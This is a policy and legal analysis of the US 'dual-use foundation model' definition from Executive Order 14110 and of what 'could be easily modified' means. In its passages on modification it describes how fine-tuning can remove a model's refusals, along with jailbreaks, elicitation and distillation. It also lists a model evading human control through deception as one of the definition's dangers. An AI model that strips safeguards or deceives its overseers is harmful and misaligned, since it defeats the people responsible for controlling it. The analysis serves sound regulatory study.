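# The US government's definition of dual-use foundation models and the phrase "could be easily modified"

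## Foundation models, open weights and the 2023 executive order

"Dual-use foundation model" is the US government's name for a large, general-purpose AI model that poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to pose one. The term comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the definition now imposes no duty on anyone by itself. Federal technical guidance still includes it, however, and members of Congress have kept borrowing its phrases. The problem behind the definition also remains, because a developer can publish a model that refuses to help with anything dangerous, and someone else can then modify it so that it no longer refuses.

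### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data and then adapted to many different tasks. The best-known kind is the language models behind chatbots. Stanford researchers coined the term in 2021 and set no minimum size. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, used it more narrowly in its 2024 report on open weights. In the report's *Glossary*, NTIA followed the executive order by including only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It also noted that foundation models in the wider sense need not have any "dual-use" capabilities.

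A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Federal documents call these numbers model weights. The developer starts with more or less random values, runs examples through the model, and adjusts the numbers after each batch to make the next guess a little less wrong. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, cut into trillions of fragments called tokens, and the model usually guesses which token comes next. NTIA's *Background* chapter in the same report notes that other things also affect how well a model works, such as its architecture and the kinds of data it handles. But what the model has learned is stored in the weights, which are just files. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

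Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training compute, and a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second for the theoretical maximum speed of a computing cluster. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed, so they take longer.

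Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, and it is one way they teach the model to refuse certain requests. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model, for example to add a language that the original data covered poorly or to remove the refusals. Either job typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Users can also alter a model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines (quantization), deleting some of the parameters (pruning), or merging several models into one.

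A single model can exist as several sets of weights: those from the initial broad training, snapshots from partway through training, and those after fine-tuning. A developer who publishes the weights from the initial training may be releasing a version that was never trained to refuse requests.

### What changes when the weights are public

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model through a web page or a programming interface. Every request and response passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can keep records, filter requests, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a recent case in which the Trump administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such a demand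 works because a single company can shut off access for all users.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Users can then run it on their own machines or rented ones and change it in any of the ways above. This helps a hospital or a bank that cannot send its records to an outside company, but it also means that the developer no longer sees what anyone does with the model. The developer cannot recall the model either, because people who already have copies can pass them on even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face removes the files. The French company Mistral AI first released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution.

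Users of closed models also get around safeguards, either with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through the developer's own interface, where the developer sells that service. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Public weights remain partly within reach of the law. The largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, though these are hard to enforce.

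Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. A developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages and watch for problems before each one, or publish a base model while keeping the finished product built on it closed. Whether strangers can obtain the weights matters most for the definition, because once they can, the developer's view of what the model is for is no longer binding.

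### "Dual-use" before and after the order

The term "dual-use" is much older than foundation models. Its best-known legal use is in export control, where 50 U.S.C. 4801(2) defines an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement applications. "Item" covers commodities, software and technology, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Standard examples are sensors, lasers and avionics. In defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 4801 similarly applies the term to products that can meet both military and nonmilitary requirements.

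In this older sense, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. How much damage it could do doesn't affect whether it qualifies, although it may well affect how strictly the government controls it. A general-purpose language model would easily qualify, since the same model can help with a school essay or with military logistics. The old test was presumably no use to the drafters of the 2023 order because it would have covered nearly every large model, and they wanted to pick out the few that needed watching.

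The 2023 executive order kept the term "dual-use" but changed the test for it. The new test is high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, and military usefulness is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of the order's examples, evading human control through deception, is not especially military.

The label has since caused some confusion. When NTIA described Mixtral 8x7B as a dual-use foundation model, it probably did not mean that it had found the model dangerous, because the agency uses "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in its glossary. Readers of federal documents have to check which sense the writer meant.

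### What the order could require, and of whom

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has force where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power over the subject. It cannot amend a statute, and a later president can revoke it by signing a new order.

Executive Order 14110 reflects these limits. Biden addressed it to federal agencies but excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of "agency". He only "encouraged" them to act. The definition of a dual-use foundation model opens with the words "For purposes of this order", so the definition did not change the meaning of any other law, even while the order was in force.

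Private companies came in by a longer route. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, and he pointed to the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950, as the authority for doing so. The companies were to report on:

- their training activities, and how they protected training against sophisticated threats;
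- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, meaning structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

Any duty on a company therefore depended on a statute and on the Commerce Department acting under it. The definition identified which companies the department should ask for information. It did not prohibit anyone from building such a model or publishing its weights.

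The executive order used the term in instructions to federal agencies as well. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, 270 days to write guidance on developing these models securely and on red-teaming them. He also commissioned the NTIA report on what happens when their weights are widely available.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, in *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count Trump gave two months later in *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Because parts of the AI order rested on emergency powers, he also reported its revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

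Revoking the Biden order did not delete the documents that agencies wrote while it was in force, and Trump dealt with those separately. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179 (reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for AI law, 15 U.S.C. 9401). It told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, as appropriate and within the law.

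### Where the wording survives

NIST's guidance still contains the definition, mainly in SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). NIST wrote this supplement to its general advice on secure software in response to Biden's instruction, and issued the final version on 26 July 2024, 270 days after he signed the order (NIST, 2024). In May 2026, NIST's online glossary still gave the full definition under *dual-use foundation model*, citing SP 800-218A as its source without mentioning the revoked order. The NTIA glossary also has the full text. None of these documents is legally binding on developers, and SP 800-218A only recommends practices.

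Members of Congress have reused the order's wording, though so far only in bills. Representative Don Beyer was the first, less than eight weeks after Biden signed the order. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), he and Anna Eshoo copied most of the definition, including "could be easily modified to exhibit" and the sentence under which a model counts even if it comes with technical safeguards. They lowered the minimum size to one billion parameters and dropped the order's three examples of dangerous tasks. They also had a different aim, which was to have the Federal Trade Commission make developers disclose information about training data, partly for the sake of copyright owners.

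Michael McCaul and three colleagues adapted the order's definition for an export-control bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have let the president require licences for exporting certain AI systems, and would have added a definition of those systems to 50 U.S.C. 4801, which already defines "dual-use". McCaul's version set no minimum size and used "foreseeably" where Biden's order has "easily". Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

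Beyer tried again in March 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). This bill moves the phrase from the definition of a foundation model to one of four alternative tests for which companies the rules cover. The other three are more than ten million monthly users, more than ten million monthly downloads, and more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Under the test containing the phrase, the risk need only be "significant", and it can be a risk to consumer protection or civil rights. The bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" from the resulting regulations but doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether a model with public weights and secret training data would qualify. If it did, the exemption would cover some of the models that outsiders can modify most easily.

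No enacted federal statute appears to contain the phrase, and some recent drafters have avoided it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give a new AI centre at NIST 180 days to define its key term, "covered artificial intelligence system". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 likewise left officials to define "covered frontier model" later.

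Anyone drafting such a definition must decide whether to judge a model as its developer releases it or as other people could modify it. The results are often similar for a closed model, because the developer controls most of what anyone can change, but they can differ greatly for an open-weight model. The 2023 definition also covers what other people could turn a model into, as does one of the tests in Beyer's 2026 bill. Both depend on the word "easily", which the order does not define.

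## What the definition says, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of the Biden administration's order is one long sentence with three examples attached, followed by the safeguards sentence, which keeps a model in the class even if it comes with technical safeguards. The long sentence sets five conditions:

- the model is "trained on broad data";
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters";
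- it is "applicable across a wide range of contexts";
- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk.

The definition lists five conditions separated by semicolons, with "and" before the last, so a model has to meet all five. A model with eight billion parameters is outside the definition however dangerous it is, and so is a huge general-purpose model that would be no use to anyone planning harm. Grammatically, "could be easily modified" applies only to the dangerous performance, so a small model doesn't qualify just because someone could easily make it bigger.

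### Broad data and self-supervision

Much of the wording comes from the Stanford researchers who coined "foundation model". They define it as a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that can be adapted to many downstream tasks. Miranda Bogen quotes this definition in *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues (2026), a collection of commentaries on legal definitions of AI. Biden's drafters added criteria for parameter count and danger. They also required a model to already be "applicable" in many contexts, rather than just adaptable, and made adaptation relevant only to the danger criterion.

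The order doesn't define "broad". A model trained on a large sample of the web clearly qualifies, and one trained only on chess games presumably doesn't. Bogen calls similar wording in a California law under-defined and expects disputes about it. The condition probably excludes few large language models, since a developer who needs trillions of tokens has to collect text from almost everywhere.

In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the training data itself, so nobody has to label anything by hand. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token of a text. "Generally" could mean that most of a particular model's training has to work this way, or only that models of this kind usually learn this way. Bogen notes that many recent gains have come from work done after the initial training. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts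 tasks and is rewarded for success. On the stricter reading, a developer who spent more on reinforcement learning than on initial training could argue that the model no longer "generally" uses self-supervision. An agency seems unlikely to accept this argument, since the word was probably carried over from Stanford's parenthesis, which described the whole class of models.

### The size floor

The closest section 3(k) comes to a numerical threshold is "at least tens of billions of parameters," which is slightly unclear. NTIA interpreted it as ten billion in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But "tens" is plural, so the developer of a 14-billion-parameter model could argue that the minimum is twenty billion. The ambiguity had little practical effect while the order was in force, because its interim reporting rules were based on training compute.

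In 2023 the parameter floor probably excluded few models that worried officials. Stability AI gave NTIA two examples of open-weight models that were catching up with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT: Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, and Falcon, with 180 billion. Both were far above the floor. A great many models from students, academic laboratories and small companies were below it, and exempting them had obvious advantages.

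But small models improved quickly. In July 2024, NTIA acknowledged in the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that many "highly capable" open-weight models had fewer than ten billion parameters and so fell outside the scope of its report. It added that the number of parameters needed for advanced capabilities might keep falling.

Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion parameters, about 1/142 of the size.

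Small models have since outscored GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, on a much harder test called GPQA. People struggle to answer its graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry even with a search engine. When David Rein and colleagues published the test in November 2023, GPT-4 scored about 39 per cent, and people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65 per cent. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an eight-billion-parameter model that scored 61 per cent on the most carefully vetted subset of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model released in 2026, scored about 82 per cent on that subset.

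Some models that run on a good laptop now do better than GPT-4 did on tests like GPQA, but fall below the definition's parameter floor. If GPT-4's general ability was a reason for concern in 2023, theirs may be too. The largest models have also improved, but the definition doesn't compare a model with its contemporaries. Exam scores don't directly measure skill at dangerous tasks, and small models have less room to store facts, which might matter for something like an obscure laboratory technique.

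Some of these small models are derived from large ones. DeepSeek made its eight-billion-parameter model by distillation, training a small Alibaba model on reasoning written out by its own 671-billion-parameter R1. R1 is above the size floor, but the distilled model is below it. Pruning can have the same effect. In 2024 Nvidia cut Mistral NeMo from twelve billion parameters to eight, retrained it briefly, and got about the same MMLU score. On NTIA's reading, only the original meets the size condition.

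Counting parameters is more complicated for a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many blocks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model has both a total and an active parameter count. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion at a time, so it meets a ten-billion minimum by either count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has 21 billion in total but only 3.6 billion active, so it meets that minimum only by its total count.

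The order uses the word "contains", which suggests counting total parameters. That is also the more sensible reading, because all the experts store what the model has learned and anyone who downloads the model gets all of them. But it leads to some odd results. For example, gpt-oss-20b meets the size condition and Qwen3.5-9B does not, even though Qwen3.5-9B uses more than twice as many parameters for each token.

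Staff at the legal research institute LawAI (2025) have suggested that the elements of a definition like this should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear, and be flexible. The size floor is fairly clear, since a developer knows the parameter count before training starts, but it does badly on the other three criteria. Developers can get round it by distilling or pruning a model. The Secretary of Commerce could update the technical conditions for reporting, but not the floor in section 3(k). As for risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the NIST unit now called CAISI, describes the parameter count's relationship to both capability and misuse as uncertain. The draft still keeps the floor. In a footnote, the institute concedes that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but it leaves them out of scope.

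The floor is a requirement, so it can only exclude models. This undercuts the defence that it was only one filter among five. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that partly redundant measures can be useful as backups, but a backup of this kind helps when it offers another way into a category. Representative Beyer's floor of one billion parameters would bring in every small model mentioned above. He kept that floor in his 2026 bill, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy.

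### A wide range of contexts

Large language models clearly meet this condition. Large models trained on something other than language are harder to classify. The best example is probably Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so it is big enough. It is also self-supervised, because its developers trained it to predict the next letter in about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, from bacteria to humans. Whether its data are "broad" is debatable, because they cover all the main branches of life but contain only DNA.

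Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, help to locate genes, and write new sequences as long as a small genome. A biologist might well call those different contexts, but the model can't summarise a contract or write software. The order has no test for whether uses like these amount to "a wide range of contexts".

The European Commission has addressed a very similar question for its own category of "general-purpose" models, and Stan Adams describes its guidelines in his entry for Lenhart and colleagues. The guidelines treat language as the kind of output that supports the widest range of abilities. They exclude some models as too narrow, such as ones that only transcribe speech or generate music, even when their training compute is above the Commission's threshold. A DNA model such as Evo 2 looks much more like a music generator than a chatbot. The guidelines have no authority over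 an American order, but they suggest that Evo 2 is too narrow to meet this clause.

Biden's drafters clearly worried about biological models, because they set a separate reporting threshold for any model trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), annotations by staff at CNAS, a Washington security think tank, Tim Fist explained that the lower threshold was meant for narrow models, not general-purpose ones. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts the largest Evo 2 model at about 2 × 10^24 operations, some twenty times the biological threshold.

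The two parts of the order don't fit together well. The reporting duty applied to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", yet the biological threshold covered models that are probably too narrow ever to be one. In *Legal Considerations*, LawAI interprets the compute thresholds as a second, temporary definition for reporting purposes only, which is likely right. The biological threshold lapsed with the order, while NIST's online glossary still has the wording of section 3(k), so a reader who relies on the glossary alone has a definition that doesn't clearly include a large DNA model.

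### The dangers, and what "such as" does

The last condition covers serious risks to security in general, to "national economic security" and to "national public health or safety", singly or together. This list matches the one in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001's definition of critical infrastructure (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)), which Biden adopted elsewhere in the order's definitions. Under the statute, a system is critical if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on those interests. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models keeps the interests but replaces "debilitating impact" with "serious risk".

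Three examples follow, introduced by "such as by":

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, "against a wide range of potential targets";
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

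"Such as" normally introduces examples, not a complete list. A model that was very good at crashing financial markets could therefore qualify through "national economic security" alone. The order's reporting rules support this reading. Until NIST had written its guidance on red-team tests, companies were to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects. Two of those, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events, aren't among the examples in section 3(k). The U.S. AI Safety Institute went further in its 2025 draft, which cited section 3(k) and included models that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people.

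The general words must have some limit, or nearly any harm would count as a matter of "safety". Lawyers often interpret general words by the examples next to them, and these examples all concern large-scale security. Ranjit Singh, who wrote the entry on the order for Lenhart and colleagues, concludes that discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers were outside the definition, and that other parts of the order and other laws dealt with them. Intimate images are a borderline case. The institute's draft shows how broadly an agency can read the general words, but it was a voluntary guideline, and nobody had a reason to challenge it.

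### Words of degree

"High levels" of performance, a "serious" risk, "substantially" lowering a barrier and "powerful" operations are matters of degree. The order gives no number, test or point of comparison for any of them.

The weapons example leaves a lot open. A chatbot that explains a textbook reaction helps a non-expert a little, but the order doesn't say whether to compare it with a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot. The "non-expert" could be a teenager or a chemistry graduate who has never handled a nerve agent. Because of the "or", help with any single stage, from design to use, is enough. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that causing serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. A model could be excellent at the design stage and still leave an amateur unable to do the laboratory work, and whether that lowers the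 barrier "substantially" is a matter of judgement.

The cyber example covers only models that both find flaws and exploit them, automatically and against many kinds of target. A model that only finds flaws, which is also what defenders want, doesn't match the example, although it could still fall under the general words. The example about human control has no word of degree and doesn't specify who does the evading. The natural reading is that the model itself deceives the people in charge of it, but a literal reader could include a model that helps a trader hide losses from a compliance department.

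Testing can narrow these questions but not settle them. The institute's draft describes a range of methods, from multiple-choice questions to "uplift" studies in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. It also warns that a simple test may suggest a dangerous capability that a more realistic one fails to confirm, so two competent testers could classify the same model differently. LawAI's *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can establish "high levels of performance" as certainly as the size of a dataset. It is also usually impossible to measure what a model can do before training it, which was a problem because the order covered planned models as well as finished ones.

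Vague wording can be useful in a definition at this level, as LawAI also acknowledges, because later interpreters can fill in the detail. The one rough number in section 3(k) was out of date within about a year, but "serious risk" still makes sense for much more capable models.

It isn't certain that any model met the danger condition when Biden signed the order. In annotations written that week, Paul Scharre of CNAS said "dual-use foundation models" was the order's name for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. He also called the three dangers "somewhat speculative", with only early signs of them in the best models. If he was right, GPT-4 may have qualified only through the modification clause, or not at all.

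Officials mostly avoided the problem. Like NTIA, the U.S. AI Safety Institute used "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model" in its draft, which in practice treats size and generality as proxies for the danger. That danger now seems less speculative, at least for cyber operations, given the government's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model.

Taken literally, though, the danger condition does exclude some very large models. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It clearly meets the conditions on data, training, size and range of use. But it is weak by later standards and would be little help to someone trying to build a weapon or hack a computer. Its weights are public, so anyone can train it further. BLOOM could be a dual-use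 foundation model only if that training would make it dangerous and count as "easy".

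## What "could be easily modified" can mean

Whether a model like BLOOM meets the definition depends on the words "easily" and "modified". The Biden administration's order contains 33 lettered definitions, including ones for technical terms such as "integer operation" and "Open RAN", but defines neither word. The clause also doesn't specify who would do the modifying, which could be the developer, a hobbyist, or an engineer working for a foreign army.

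Two of the order's other definitions help a little in interpreting "easily". The definition of "synthetic content" includes images and text that algorithms have "significantly modified". "Significantly" describes the size of a change, whereas "easily" describes the effort it takes, so a drastic change to a model can count if it takes little effort, and a slight one may not if it takes a year. The definition of watermarking also depends on effort, because it covers information that is "typically difficult to remove". As with "easily", the drafters didn't specify for whom, and they apparently chose to leave such judgements to whoever applied the order.

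### Four kinds of change

People can make a model more dangerous in at least four ways: removing its safeguards, drawing out a skill it already has, teaching it a new skill, and copying a skill into it from another model.

Removing safeguards is the clearest case. Suppose a chatbot learned a lot of virology from its training data and was then trained to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous. Because the model already has the knowledge, someone with the weights only needs to fine-tune it on examples of compliant answers until it stops refusing. NTIA pointed out that the person can then distribute the altered model freely, which limits how much protection the original safeguards provide.

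A jailbreak can have much the same effect without any change to the weights. In the July 2024 draft of its guidelines on misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined jailbreaking separately from fine-tuning, as any method that makes a model act against its designer's intentions. That definition is broad enough to include fine-tuning away a model's refusals. The institute dropped its definition of jailbreaking from the January 2025 draft.

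Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a skill that a model already has. A model may do badly at a task because the tester worded the request poorly or gave it no tools. In the 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended trying out prompts and software on practice tasks, reading the transcripts to see why the model failed, and supplying tools that a human expert would use, such as a debugger or a web browser. It reported that models in joint pilot studies with its British counterpart did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. Extra computing power can also help because it lets a model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one.

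Elicitation can include fine-tuning, but most of these methods don't change the weights. This matters because the order defines an "AI model", which is a component of an information system, separately from an "AI system", which is any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. Section 3(k) is about models, so strictly, connecting a model to a debugger modifies a system but not the model.

A model that needs only a better prompt fits "exhibits" more naturally than "modified", because it can already do the task. Tools are harder to classify, because a model with a debugger may manage something that the model alone can't. A strict reader could conclude that neither word covers the combination. That would be odd when so many people use models with tools, and an agency would probably have treated performance with ordinary tools as performance that the model "exhibits".

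Teaching a model a new skill is different because the knowledge has to come from outside the model. A developer might have filtered virology out of the training data, or used "unlearning", further training meant to erase harmful knowledge. Someone with the weights could then fine-tune the model on the missing material. The glossaries in both of the institute's drafts describe fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model to a task or "mildly modify a model's behavior". This description covers new tasks as well as new behaviour, and it is the closest either glossary comes to linking fine-tuning with the word "modified" in the definition.

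At least some developers take the possibility seriously. In its 2024 comments to NTIA, the model-sharing company Hugging Face mentioned StarCoder 2, a code-writing model whose developers removed known malware from the training data to make the model harder to fine-tune for misuse. Experiments on adding missing skills have had mixed results, and the difficulty depends a good deal on the skill.

Distillation, or copying a skill from one model to another, modifies only the model being trained. Training an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers is fine-tuning with another model as the source of data, and it may well be easier than collecting the data from human experts. The stronger model's weights stay the same, so it has not been modified, even if its answers helped to create a dangerous model. The new model has to meet the definition by itself, including the minimum size.

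Neither of the institute's glossaries has an entry for distillation. The closest topic in the drafts is "extraction attacks", in which an outsider tries to reconstruct all or part of a closed model from its responses. The institute treated these as a security problem. Its 2025 definition of "unauthorized access" includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model or its risky capabilities. The definition covers some copying of closed models, but as theft rather than modification.

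Merging an open-weight model with another that has a dangerous skill could add that skill without any new data, so merging belongs with fine-tuning and distillation. Quantization and pruning also modify a model, but they don't normally make it more capable.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether "modified" covers changes that give a model new skills. A narrow reading covers only changes that make existing skills available, mainly the removal of safeguards, while a broad reading covers both kinds of change.

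### What the rest of the order suggests

The first argument for the narrow reading is that "exhibits" makes the main test what a model does now. The modification clause looks like a short extension of that test to models that are one step from meeting it. "Modified" also suggests that the same model remains afterwards. The drafters used other verbs for larger undertakings. Under section 4.2(a), companies had to report on "training, developing, or producing" models. Someone who spends months teaching a general model advanced chemistry has arguably developed a new one.

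There is also a practical reason not to count all further training, because with enough of it almost any large general-purpose model could become good at something dangerous. The danger condition would then exclude almost no such models, and the definition would in effect depend only on size and generality. The word "easily" can prevent this without a narrow meaning for "modified". Someone who reads "modified" broadly can accept that teaching a skill is a modification and still exclude BLOOM because the teaching would take too much work.

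The best argument for the broad reading is that the safeguards sentence already keeps a model in the class when its developer has added safeguards. If "modified" meant only removing those safeguards, the modification clause would add very little. Lawyers usually try to avoid readings that make part of a text redundant, and the obvious thing for the clause to add is coverage of models that could easily be given a new skill. This isn't conclusive, since drafters sometimes repeat themselves to be safe, and the clause would also be less redundant if "modified" included elicitation.

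Section 2(a), a statement of general policy, also gives some support to the broad reading. It calls for testing to help ensure that AI systems are "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". The pairing suggests that modification is different from misuse, so that tricking a model with a clever prompt counts as misuse and retraining it counts as modification. "Dangerous" describes the outcome, and the phrase does not limit modifications to removing safeguards. Still, the passage is about AI systems, which include the surrounding software, and it may be only a loose list of things that go wrong.

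The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) refers to "potential dual-use foundation models", probably because many of the models didn't exist yet. The duty to report test results, by contrast, covers only models that a company has "developed". The word "potential" is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for a broad reading, in which the drafters cared about what models could become.

A narrow reader can also argue from the order's wording elsewhere. Section 4.1(b) asks the Department of Energy for tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, and section 4.2(c) refers to models with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. The drafters evidently had a way to refer to models that might turn out to be dangerous, and they didn't use it in section 3(k), so "easily modified" looks like a deliberately tighter choice. But the comparison doesn't settle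 what "modified" means, because the word that makes the phrase tighter is "easily".

On balance, the broad reading fits the text better. "Modified" most naturally covers any change to the weights, whether it removes a refusal or adds a skill, and "easily" excludes changes that take too much work. Prompting belongs under "exhibits". The order was in force for less than fifteen months, and no court appears to have interpreted the clause in that time, so this argument rests on the wording alone.

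### How easy, and for whom

On the broad reading, the definition's scope depends almost entirely on "easily", which could refer to money, computing power, data, expertise or time. The word also needs a point of comparison. NTIA compared modifying a model with training one from scratch, and by that standard almost all fine-tuning is easy. But a relative standard gets looser as models become more expensive to build. One per cent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, which is a small expense for a large company but more than most individuals can afford.

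Modifying an existing model stops making much sense above some cost. Hugging Face cited a report that the company Databricks had trained a competitive language model for about $10 million. Anyone prepared to spend that much on modifying a model could consider building one instead, and it would be strange to call such a modification easy.

**Computing power.** Hugging Face distinguished available weights from accessible ones, because many people who could download a large model have neither the machines nor the skill to run it. Training a model takes more computing power than running it. A common way to fine-tune all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than a terabyte for a model with 70 billion. Other methods need far less memory because they freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. The same change can be easy or hard depending on the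 method, and renting machines from a cloud provider makes it easier.

**Data.** Removing refusals takes examples of a model complying with requests, which are easy to write. Teaching a model a rare laboratory technique takes accurate material about it, which may be scarce or secret. Hugging Face told NTIA that harmful fine-tuning requires collecting a dataset of harmful uses, and that limiting access to such datasets is another layer of protection. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in light regulation of open-weight models, but its argument is sound for skills that few people have written about. The argument is weaker where another model can supply the examples.

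How easily someone can modify a model depends on their expertise in both machine learning and the relevant science, and they may have one without the other. A machine-learning engineer, for example, may know how to fine-tune a model but be unable to tell whether its chemistry is right. The institute's 2025 advice on chemical and biological risks suggests rating an attacker's scientific expertise separately from their ability to use models, which includes building tools, getting around safeguards and fine-tuning on private data.

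**Time.** A change that takes an afternoon is easier than one that takes six months, even if both cost the same. Ease also depends on when the model is judged, because people publish new methods after its release. A model that was hard to modify one year may be easy to modify the next, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Section 3(k) doesn't specify a date for this judgment. In 2024 the institute advised testers of safeguards to specify the period their results should cover, because attackers will have access to anything that becomes public during that period.

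These measures can conflict. Fine-tuning on a rare technique might take a few hours of computing but a year of collecting data. It seems fair to judge the whole job by its hardest part, since a short computing time doesn't help someone who can't get the data.

Whether a modification is easy also depends on who is making it. A layperson with no programming experience can't fine-tune a large model without a lot of help, so very little would be easy by that standard. A government with its own laboratories and data centres could manage nearly any modification, so a standard based on states would cover nearly every large model. Hugging Face argued that states wouldn't need open-weight models and would probably prefer to build their own. If so, states are a poor basis for the standard in this clause.

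The most sensible standard is whether a skilled engineer with a modest budget could easily modify the model, particularly if its weights are open. Once one such engineer posts the modified weights, everyone else can download them. A layperson's inability to fine-tune therefore offers little protection, unless the engineer has a reason to keep the new model private.

The "non-experts" in the order's weapons example are people trying to design, make, obtain or use a weapon. They need not be the people who modify the model. An experienced engineer could remove the model's refusals, and an amateur with no technical training could then ask it about weapons. The examples about cyberattacks and human control don't mention non-experts.

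If the engineer never shares the modified model, it doesn't lower the barrier for anyone else. So a modification that only an expert can make fits the weapons example best when the expert is likely to share the model. If the expert is the one who wants the weapon, the model might still qualify under the definition's general wording about serious risk.

### What federal guidance and commenters added

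Neither draft of the institute's guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, explains the clause. Both repeat it in the glossary and the section on scope, but neither sets a cost, a number of hours or a level of skill beyond which modification is no longer easy. Both do give a good deal of advice on how to test what other people could modify a model to do.

In July 2024 the institute advised developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with the model's weights and the ability to connect it to other tools. Testers were to use a system they had "reasonably optimized" for the task. The January 2025 version of the guidance is more specific about methods, recommending getting the best possible performance through prompts, surrounding software, fine-tuning or other means. In both versions, the institute advises developers to interpret the results with allowance for the possibility that a real attacker may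 put in more effort than the testers did.

This approach is broader than the definition because Section 3(k) covers only easy modifications, whereas the institute wanted developers to consider whatever a plausible attacker might do, easy or not. For a well-funded group, that could include months of fine-tuning on private data. The approach makes sense for managing risk, but it can't be used to decide which modifications count as easy.

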